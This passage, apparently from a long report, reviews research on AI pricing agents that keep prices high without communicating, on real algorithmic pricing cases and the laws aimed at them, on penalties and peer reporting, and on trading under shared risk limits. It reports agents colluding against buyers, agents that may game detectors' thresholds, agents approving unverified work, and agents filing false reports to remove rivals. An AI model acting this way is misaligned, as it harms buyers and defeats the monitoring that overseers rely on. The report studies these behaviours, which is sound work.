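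The clearest examples are four markets in which every Gemini seller stayed near its opening price of 3.00. So few customers bought at this price that each seller earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the equilibrium profit. According to the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have earned about 0.54. The agents described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave.

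This looks much more like the exploration problem than a successful threat. The difference matters for predicting prices, because a patient seller that fears retaliation will keep its price high as long as the threat is credible. But a seller whose price is high only because it hasn't tried lower ones might cut it as soon as a better model or prompt leads it to experiment. More capable agents could therefore make some of these markets more competitive, although they might also learn to punish price cuts more effectively.

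Some experiments suggest that some agents consider how a rival will respond. Bichler and colleagues describe agents that declined a profitable price cut because they expected it to lower their rival's future prices. In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it otherwise. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. They reached the highest permitted price in round 21.

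### What the sellers can see

Results from another experiment suggest that Lee's conclusion that the tendency to collude is a property of the model is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a profit index of 0.79 in Lee's markets of four sellers, but Lee and Park measured only 0.37 with two sellers and 0.19 with three. If the model alone determined the outcome, one would expect higher values in the smaller markets, since coordination is usually easier in smaller groups.

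Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Lee's agents saw a table of the last 20 rounds and their own previous plans, whereas Lee and Park's saw the latest prices and their total profit so far. Lee also measured profits only after most markets had settled, while Lee and Park averaged over the whole run.

Bichler and colleagues tested the effect of such choices directly. One version of their agent set a new price every round after reading the full record of recent prices, including its rival's. Another read a summary of its own results but didn't see its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each price on a list, and a program used those probabilities to draw its prices until the next update.

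In a market where the cheapest seller takes every buyer, pairs of the first agent kept prices high, and buyers received 15 percent of the total gains from trade. Pairs of the second agent priced close to the competitive level, and buyers received 95 percent. The researchers then changed the first agent one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' products differed. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent had to choose from a list of prices or give probabilities for them. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the rise above the equilibrium price. The full set of changes reduced that rise to 13 percent of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Each change was tested in only five runs, and individual runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

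Hiding prices does not always restore competition. In a market with one agent of each kind, the second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The first agent repeatedly raised its price to the ceiling of 0.36 and occasionally cut it to win back customers. Buyers paid the lower of the two prices, which averaged 0.26. That was below the 0.356 they paid when both agents could see prices, but about twice the top of the competitive range. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

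Adding sellers had no consistent effect in Bichler's experiments either. Three-agent markets that mixed the two kinds of agent ended at or near the competitive price, but four agents of the first kind held the ceiling price from round 74 until the end, even though buyers always chose the cheapest seller. Each of these markets was also run only once.

Firms may want agents like these even when prices do not rise. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning programs, an agent that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit, mostly by charging slightly less than its opponent. Buyers kept between 72 and 84 percent of the gains from trade. The first firm to adopt such an agent could therefore benefit its customers, but the effect after its rivals adopt one depends on how all the firms set up their agents.

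### Does an agent's reasoning reveal collusion?

Language models can explain the prices they set, so a regulator might hope to detect collusion by reading their reasoning. Lee and Park compared agents' explanations with their behavior in markets of two sellers. They used another language model to extract the causes each agent gave for its decisions, then ran statistical tests on the record of prices, sales and profits to estimate which causes had actually affected those decisions.

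GPT-5's explanations matched its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but it still charged more than the equilibrium price, so an accurate explanation doesn't guarantee that a seller is competing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profit, but its explanations scored only 0.68.

The paper's results only partly support its subtitle, which claims that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect collusion". The Claude models wrote openly about cooperating and set their prices accordingly, so someone reading their reasoning could have identified the problem. The paper concludes only that such monitoring is not enough by itself. Its test of intent also has a weakness, because it counts a seller as neutral whenever the seller matches its rival's last price. Two sellers that matched each other at the monopoly price would therefore count as neutral in every round.

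Lee's results illustrate why searching agents' notes for suspicious words would be a poor way to detect collusion. DeepSeek agents described their final price as tacit collusion even in markets that had settled near the competitive price. GPT agents used words such as "collude" in only 0.1 percent of their notes, yet markets made up entirely of GPT sellers had the highest average price. These sellers seem to have reached that price by following one another's small price changes, without stating any plan to cooperate. Comparing prices with costs would have revealed the high prices in these markets.

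### A gain for sellers and a loss for buyers

Sellers that reach the monopoly price have done what they were rewarded for. In Lee's market, moving from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price raises the four sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per round and lowers the buyers' surplus by 0.66. The difference of 0.18 is lost surplus from purchases that no longer take place, so nobody receives it.

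Profit is a useful proxy for how well a seller serves buyers only while sellers must compete. A seller facing competition can earn more by cutting its costs or improving its product. Once rivals stop undercutting one another, profit can rise even though buyers get less. The systems' actions reinforce each other, since one seller's high price makes high prices more profitable for other sellers.

A shared profit motive does not guarantee good results, even for the sellers. In markets made up entirely of GPT sellers, the sellers acted in step but earned less profit than they would have at equilibrium, and they left buyers slightly worse off than a monopoly would have.

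### What simulations leave out

The simulated markets are closed, whereas in most real markets high profits attract new sellers, and buyers can negotiate, wait or look elsewhere. Real costs and demand also change, so it is harder to tell whether a rival has cut its price to win customers or because its supplies became cheaper. Lee's sellers faced the same costs and demand in every round, so they could interpret one another's behaviour unusually easily.

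Time is another difficulty. Two hundred rounds last about eight days if a firm changes its prices every hour, but more than six months if it changes them daily. A manager who saw profits collapse at a price of 3.00 would probably step in long before the end of Lee's experiment. That would help buyers in this case, but the same manager might leave a profitable high price alone.

Language models have also been trained on economics textbooks, which discuss similar pricing games. An agent that recognises the exercise in a simulation may behave differently when it sets prices for thousands of products with messy sales data. The models also change quickly. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to become outdated, and the fragility study found very different prices after switching from a small DeepSeek model to GPT-5-mini.

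The simulations show that agents with separate profit goals can keep prices high without exchanging messages, and that changing their patience, information or rivals can greatly affect the result. They cannot show how often real firms use comparable agents or which combinations of agents meet in the same market. To answer those questions, researchers need records of real prices before and after competing firms adopted pricing software.

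## Pricing software in real markets and the effect of penalties

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel nearby. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study pricing software, which became widely available to the stations in 2017. Stations with local competitors earned higher margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

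### Petrol stations in Germany

No public list shows which stations use pricing software, so Clark, Ershov and two colleagues inferred it from how each station behaved. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes their method, which used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

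A good manager might both buy the software and earn more without it, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever their managers are like. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had.

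*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. Margins did not change where only one adopted it. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant change in their average margin, and their highest prices fell. This is the best evidence that the software weakened competition, since a program that only predicted demand or costs better should have helped stations without competitors too.

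The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival always matches the cut. This finding is partly a result of the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the signs of adoption, but the method does not explain the difference between cuts and rises.

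The inferred adoption dates are the weakest part of the study. A new pricing policy at head office could also change several measures within a month at many of the brand's stations, and the method would then attribute the policy's effects to the software. The earlier version, which used three measures, counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 percent. Both figures depend on the choice of measures, although the estimate for markets where every station adopted was similar in both versions.

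*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, points out that it is also unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a product from one vendor, a2i Systems. If two rivals used it, their prices might have moved together because of the common design, or because the vendor had data from both. The study makes a good case that pricing software raised prices, but it can't show that independent programs coordinated. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey which stations use which software.

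### Public prices and pooled data

Many sellers on Amazon use repricing software, which automatically changes a seller's price when a rival's publicly visible price changes. Lee cites research by Leon Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. A program that always undercuts the cheapest rival drives prices down. Musolff found that some sellers' programs regularly raised their prices again, often overnight, and that rivals' programs then raised theirs too before the undercutting resumed.

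Cycles like this do not prove that software has learned to collude. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites a 2007 study that found the same pattern in petrol prices, with many small cuts followed by a large rise. Prices can also rise without coordination when some sellers have faster software than others. A slow seller has less reason to cut its price if a fast rival will undercut it within the hour. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that unequal adoption raises all sellers' prices. In Germany, by contrast, margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted pricing software.

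RealPage, the best-known American vendor of rent-setting software, recommended rents to landlords using private data from their competitors, including the rents that tenants paid. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared American apartment buildings that used such software with buildings that did not. Buildings with the software raised rents faster when the local market was strong and cut them faster when it was weak, which is what better forecasting would produce. But the researchers also found signs of coordination, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment in these buildings. That figure depends on their model of how tenants choose between apartments.

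A vendor that pools private data from competing landlords acts as a channel between them, even if they never speak to each other. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Repricing software on Amazon is much closer to the simulated sellers that matched each other's public prices. The German stations could resemble either case, depending on what software they used.

### Laws that look for an agreement

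American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices or a firm's independent decision to match a rival. When several competitors pool private information through the same vendor and follow its advice, plaintiffs can point to something that resembles an agreement. According to Clark and Ershov, plaintiffs had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage by 2023.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the proposal, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, train its models on private data only if it was at least 12 months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It could still recommend rents based on public listings. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Landlords separately agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' claims.

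A similar case against hotels in Las Vegas failed. The hotels used the same pricing software, but the guests who sued did not claim that it passed one hotel's confidential data to another. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the hotels' licences for the software did not themselves restrain competition.

Two states have gone further than federal law. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

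New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can count as a party to an unlawful agreement even without contacting another landlord. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

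Neither law clearly covers sellers that run separate programs and respond to each other's public prices. If two German petrol stations bought software from different vendors and both programs learned to match every price cut, drivers would pay more, but the stations would share no algorithm and pool no data. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have concentrated on communication because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because they cannot see the pricing rule in a manager's head. When sellers use separate programs, there may be no communication for authorities to find.

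Dropping the requirement of an agreement would create another problem, because a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Firms need to watch those prices to compete, and a ban on responding to them would prevent price cuts as well as price rises.

Some economists would regulate the pricing rule instead, because a program's rule is written in its code. Clark and Ershov describe proposals to ban rules that make collusion more likely and to test programs in simulated markets before firms use them. For example, an authority might flag a program that punishes every price cut to keep prices high. This should work best for simple repricing software. Nobody can read a language model's pricing rule from its code. Small changes in its prompt or in the prices it is given can also alter its behaviour, so an agent that passed the test might still behave differently in use.

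Regulators would also have to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that opened at the highest price earned less than the rivals that settled slightly below it. A fine for raising the price would fall on that seller and not on the rivals that earned more.

Germany now allows petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, as *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* describes. The rule applies to every station and requires no proof that stations agreed on prices. It might make coordination harder by preventing a pricing program from testing its rivals with repeated increases. But it also gives all stations an obvious time to raise prices together, and the paper cites Italian evidence that infrequent, large price changes can help petrol companies coordinate.

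### Changing conduct or satisfying the detector

A penalty that applies to every seller is itself a correlated incentive. It can push them all towards competition, or towards whatever the authority's detector fails to notice. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which a penalty should deter collusion:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding for one round, *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. In Lee's market of four sellers, charging the monopoly price brings each seller an extra 0.12 per round. If the authority detects this one time in ten, the sanction must cost at least 1.2, or six rounds of profit at the monopoly price.

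A seller can respond to a large sanction by giving up the extra profit, or by keeping it and changing whatever the detector measures, which lowers *p*, the probability of detection. The number of detected violations falls either way, so distinguishing the two responses requires a separate measure of prices or buyers' losses.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents, which could not exchange messages, each ran a firm that could make two goods. Such firms can divide the market by each taking over one good. The researchers scored this division from 0 to 4, based on how far one firm dominated each good and how far each firm specialised, compared with the equilibrium. They ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules.

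| Rules | Average score | Markets with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

Under the prohibition, agents were told not to collude or divide the market, but they faced no penalty if they did. Its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 in markets with two Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 in markets with two GPT-5 Mini agents. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and occasional suspensions. The score fell with every combination of models.

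However, the program monitored the same two things that made up the score, dominance and specialisation. Each round, the prompt also included a notice listing the kinds of behaviour being monitored and how agents could regain good standing. The lower scores therefore show that the agents responded to the program, but not whether buyers were better off.

A calculation shows that the experiment's collusion score can miss a joint cut in output that raises prices. The experiment copied its market from earlier research, in which a good's price was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm had a unit cost of 40 for one good and 50 for the other. In equilibrium, the lower-cost producer of each good makes 46.7 units, the other makes 26.7, and the price is 63.33. If both firms cut all their output by a quarter, the price rises to 72.50 and each firm earns about 10 percent more. The firms' shares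 of each good do not change, so the score is 0, or "no evidence" of collusion.

The score can also make a market look worse for buyers than it is. Agents in the earlier research often settled on about 80 units from one firm and 5 from the other. Under the same formula, the price would be 57.50, which is below the equilibrium price, but the market would get the top score of 4. In the new experiment, total profits were 16 percent lower with enforced sanctions than with no rules, though the fines probably account for some of the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, but none of their results show that the agents cut output in the way described here.

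*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* provides better evidence about the effect on buyers because it measured prices. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in a market with an equilibrium price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, they charged 1.73 on average. Adding a warning that the market was monitored lowered this to 1.58. When the experimenter instead deducted damages from the sellers' profits without mentioning monitoring, the average price fell to 1.51.

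These damages grew with how far and how long a seller's price stayed above equilibrium. The agents saw only their reduced profit, so they had no description of a detector to work around, and the direct way to avoid the deduction was to charge less. In a model of cartels that the paper draws on, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine does not affect it.

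The experiment used one model and only seven runs per condition, and its regulator knew the equilibrium price, which no real authority does. Adding a third seller worked better than either the warning or the damages. This seller chose its prices at random around 1.47, and the two agents then charged 1.33, below the new market's equilibrium price.

### When the reward ends but the behaviour continues

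*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether collusion stops once it no longer benefits the agents, as an authority or a company might expect. It used pairs of agents on a task like the one Rzeczpospolita described, where approving a partner's work requires a complete log that is too long to send. Each agent looked for bugs in a separate piece of code, and its partner then decided whether to approve that check. Agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and since the work was usually sound, approving it without the log usually earned the points.

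Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had approved unverified work in two episodes, then saved their history and restarted the pair from it under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents again approved unverified work, based on 15 saved histories for each model.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
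| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never both approved unverified work, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. Once it had started, the agents' memory of past episodes was enough to keep it going. Erasing part of that memory usually did not stop it, but GPT-6-Luna stopped once it could no longer see its past messages.

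The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, but it was a weak test of penalties in general. An agent that approved sound work earned 10 points and then lost 10, for a net of 0. Rejecting the same work was a wrong verdict, so it also earned 0. The penalty cancelled the gain from breaking the rule without making it worthwhile to follow the rule, except when an agent suspected that the work was faulty. A larger penalty might have worked. The agents also had only four episodes to notice this one.

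The audit message, which named the violation, had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the penalty alone. Approvals fell in all 15 of its histories. The other two models mostly continued as before.

Replacing one agent also had a limited effect. When the reward had ended, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve unverified work too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent reached mutual approval within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new.

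These figures measure how often agents broke a rule, not how much harm they did. In another test, Cahyono removed the limit on message length, so that agents could send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Now able to follow the rule, the other agent approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that anyone who finds many agents breaking the same rule should first ask whether they can follow it.

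The study is only indirect evidence about pricing. The agents could send each other short messages, so their coordination was not necessarily tacit. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but even new agents there did not price competitively, so it was impossible to tell whether high prices had persisted or were just the agents' starting point. Language-model sellers often keep records of past prices and notes on their own strategy, similar to the memories that mattered in Cahyono's task. A company that changes such an agent's goal but leaves its notes in place should not assume that its prices will change.

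### Enforcement by other agents

A central authority may be unable to watch every agent, so some researchers have considered letting agents report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings, where agents promoted products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished from a shared lake. Each setting had rules against harmful conduct, such as deceptive advertising. In the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

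Half of the agents in each simulation were "bad". The researchers made some of them by training a model on insecure code and bad advice, which had nothing to do with the simulations. These agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. On social media and in the chatbot contest, they also filed many false reports against competitors, and some wrote in their reasoning that this would eliminate rivals. As a result, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

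In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest. An agent competing for votes benefits from removing any rival, whether or not the rival has broken a rule, while an agent sharing a lake benefits most from removing a rival that takes too many fish. But when the researchers instead created bad agents by prompting them to win at all costs, the agents reported others indiscriminately, and most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

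Punishing false reports helped only if the punishment allowed for honest mistakes. In one version, a small language model checked each report, and the system removed any agent whose report the model rejected. This worked very well against some kinds of bad agent, but it was worse than removing agents at random against the specially trained ones in the chatbot contest, because good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports too.

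The most reliable system gave each agent a reputation,

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *F*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker accepted and *F* is a penalty for those it rejected. The penalty grows with each false report. If the first adds 3 to *F*, the next adds 6 and the one after that adds 9. An agent with five accepted reports and one rejected report has a reputation of 0.64, while one with five accepted and three rejected has 0.27. Reports from agents with a low reputation carry less weight and may not trigger a check at all. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

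Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each system removed, using another language model to judge who had broken the rules. They did not measure whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better. A system that removes rule-breakers accurately could still improve the population through selection, even if no agent changed its conduct.

Peer reporting would be difficult in a market with high prices because a seller gains when its rivals charge more, so it has no reason to report them for doing so. It would most like to remove the rival that cuts prices.

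## Trading systems under common risk limits

A risk limit caps the loss a trading firm may expose itself to, which protects the firm by making it hold less when markets become dangerous. But when many firms follow the same limit, they all have to sell at the same time. This can do harm even though the firms, unlike the pricing agents in the previous section, are not evading a rule.

### How a prudent rule makes everyone sell

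Suppose a firm holds a single asset and may lose no more than $2 million on a bad day, which it defines as a fall of two standard deviations in the asset's price. Its largest permitted holding is

*H* = *L*/(2*σ*),

where *L* is the loss limit and *σ* is the standard deviation of daily price changes. If *σ* is 1 percent, the firm may hold $100 million. If price swings double and *σ* rises to 2 percent, the firm has to halve its holding to $50 million.

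This is sensible for one firm in a large market. But ten firms with the same asset and limit would sell $500 million between them, which is enough to move prices. If every $100 million they have sold adds, say, 0.2 percentage points to *σ*, the first sales tighten the limit and force more sales.

| Stage | Daily swings (*σ*) | Permitted holding per firm | Total sold by the ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
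| Before the shock | 1.00% | $100.0 million | 0 |
| Outside shock | 2.00% | $50.0 million | $500 million |
| After the first sales | 3.00% | $33.3 million | $667 million |
| After the second sales | 3.33% | $30.0 million | $700 million |
| Final level | 3.41% | $29.3 million | $707 million |

A firm following this rule alone would sell about half its holding and settle at $47.5 million. When ten firms follow it, each sells 71 percent. The example leaves out losses from the falling price, which would force further sales if the firms' limits shrank with their capital.

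The damage comes from an externality, since each firm's limit accounts for its own possible losses but not for the extra swings its sales cause for the other nine. Variety helps, because if only five of the ten firms followed the limit and the rest kept their holdings, each of the five would settle at $38.2 million. A limit based on average swings over several years would also prevent the rush to sell, but it would leave firms overexposed if the danger persisted.

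This example works without AI because the firms need only a shared rule and a public price. AI could make matters worse by making firms' rules more alike. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes researchers who expected this as AI sped up the adoption of the best methods for measuring and managing risk. They thought it would probably strengthen the forces behind fire sales, in which owners have to sell quickly at low prices.

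### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by formula suffered the worst losses in their history. A typical fund bought shares that its formulas rated as cheap and sold borrowed shares rated as expensive, so it could profit whether the market rose or fell. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

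If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a loss of even seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years. Goldman Sachs was therefore almost certainly using the wrong distribution, probably because it estimated ordinary swings from a period when similar funds were not all selling at once.

The leading explanation is that funds with similar portfolios cut their borrowing at the same time. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own money and may hold shares worth up to five times that amount. If it holds $100 million of shares and they fall by 4 percent, the shares are worth $96 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $16 million. It may now hold only $80 million of shares, so it must sell $16 million, which lowers prices for every fund that owns them.

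Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, tested this explanation from outside the funds. They simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares and found signs that such portfolios were being sold off from July 2007 until the end of the year. They also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who buys from people in a hurry to sell and resells when the price recovers. This strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it, which suggests that selling continued for longer than usual. They concluded that many funds were reducing their borrowing and that real market makers suddenly began withdrawing money on 8 August.

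Khandani and Lo used transaction records to identify a brief wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They called these findings conjectures and, in an earlier version of their work, described their evidence as indirect.

The simulations are good evidence that similar portfolios lost money together while someone was selling heavily, but they cannot show who sold first or why. Some funds may have reached a risk limit, while others may have sold because their lenders demanded cash or their managers lost confidence. August 2007 is therefore better evidence that similar holdings are dangerous than that identical risk rules are.

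### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Common risk limits can harm a market by making firms trade too much at once, but learning programs can also harm it by trading too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two speculators know exactly what an asset is worth. In each period, they choose how much to trade while other people trade at random. A market maker sets one price based on total orders, and the asset then pays out its true value.

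Each speculator is a Q-learning program, the same simple type that Calvano and colleagues used for sellers. It receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but never the other speculator's orders. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times.

When two speculators know that an asset is underpriced, each can profit by buying it, but each one's purchases raise the price that both pay. The study's formulas show that two competing speculators move the price two thirds of the way from its usual level to the true value. If they acted as a cartel, they would move it only halfway and earn 12.5 percent more. In the main experiment with little random trading, the trading programs reached an average profit index of 0.75, with profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. The formulas imply that the price then moves only about 58 percent of the way to the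 true value.

The programs reached these profits in one of two ways, depending mainly on how much random trading there was. When there was little random trading and many other investors traded without regard to news, the programs learned to punish each other. If the last price had moved more than restrained trading would explain, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced their profits.

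Dou and colleagues showed this by adding an unexpected order to the random trades. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual trade did not change what the speculators did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent each set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, although neither speculator had done anything wrong. When the researchers stopped the programs from seeing the previous price, the profit index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the punishments kept profits high.

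When there was a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't infer from the price whether a rival had traded aggressively. They still earned more than the competitive profit, this time because of a shared learning bias. As a simplified example, suppose a cautious trade always earns 10, while a bold one earns either 62 or −38 with equal probability, for an average of 12. A program that loses 38 on its first bold trade may never try another, and so never learn that bold trades earn more on average. If it earns 62, it will keep making bold trades until its estimate of their value falls to a realistic level. Only bad luck leaves a lasting error, so the programs become too cautious. When both have this bias, each benefits from the other's caution.

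To check for punishment in this setting, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period. That program earned more at the other's expense, but the other did not respond. When there was little random trading, the same test had led both programs to trade aggressively in the next period, and both had lost money. The profit index was highest when random trading was either very light or very heavy.

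In both cases, when the speculators made higher profits, prices reflected less of what they knew. The market also became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more. Adding speculators weakened both effects. Hiding or delaying prices might disrupt learned punishment, but it would not reduce the learning bias and would inconvenience everyone else who relies on those prices.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. His objection matters for the law, and it is most persuasive for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues accept might not count as collusion under Calvano's definition. It does not affect their finding that prices became less accurate.

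A more serious doubt is whether real trading programs would learn the same behaviour. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second, even 20 million would take more than three years of normal trading hours. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But competing funds would presumably train their programs separately, and programs that had never traded against each other might not recognise each other's punishments, like the Hanabi players with incompatible conventions. The learning bias is more likely to survive separate training, because it comes from random losses and does not depend on a particular rival.

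### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models herd less than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the people with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

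The traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and could see the current price and all earlier trades. Before learning which signal they had, traders stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The computer then picked one trader to act, and the price changed in response.

In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so the best choice was always to follow one's own signal. In the other, the price adjusted slowly because the market maker doubted that there was any news. Earlier trades therefore contained information not yet in the price, and copying them could be profitable. The table combines the main results with a breakdown of the human decisions that Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026. It leaves out errors, cases with no clear crowd to follow, and refusals to trade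 regardless of the signal. The professionals refused to trade regardless of the signal in 12 percent of decisions when the price adjusted fully and 16.5 percent when it adjusted slowly, while the models almost never did.

| Decision | People, full price response | Models, full price response | People, slow response | Models, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
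| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Copied the crowd whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The models never herded in these tests, and the professionals rarely did. The larger difference is that the models followed their own signals much more consistently. This was partly a mistake, because most of them ignored the information in earlier trades. In one case where the price responded slowly to trades, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to sell after a bad signal. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was the better choice in both cases.

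The same mistake can make models act alike without copying anyone. A model that values the asset at 30 after a bad signal will buy it at any price below 30, even if the price is low because many well-informed traders have sold. In the version with a full price response, two agents did this at 15.52. If many firms used such a model, they might all start buying a falling asset at the same price.

Companies would also have a reason to correct the models' mistaken reluctance to herd. Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was profitable. In the version where prices responded slowly, the models then copied the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 units of the experiment's currency. Changing the stakes had little effect, even when each unit was worth nothing or a million pounds. The reluctance to herd may therefore disappear once firms give the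 models instructions designed to raise profits.

Another test changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. A person might occasionally make the same mistake, but every firm relying on Claude 3.5 would have made it at the same time.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make traders' reactions more varied, because each agent relies on its own information. But two firms that buy the same data and use the same model would receive the same signal and probably make the same trade. Hansen and Lee deliberately left the effects of shared models and collusion to other research. Their results also do not reduce the danger from common risk limits, since none of the ten firms in the earlier example copied another.

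How regulators can limit herding depends on its cause. Hansen and Lee argue that greater transparency and temporary trading halts can limit herding that stems from panic or poor judgment. Profitable herding is harder to prevent without fixing the underlying problem, such as a bank that really is short of capital.

### What regulators know so far

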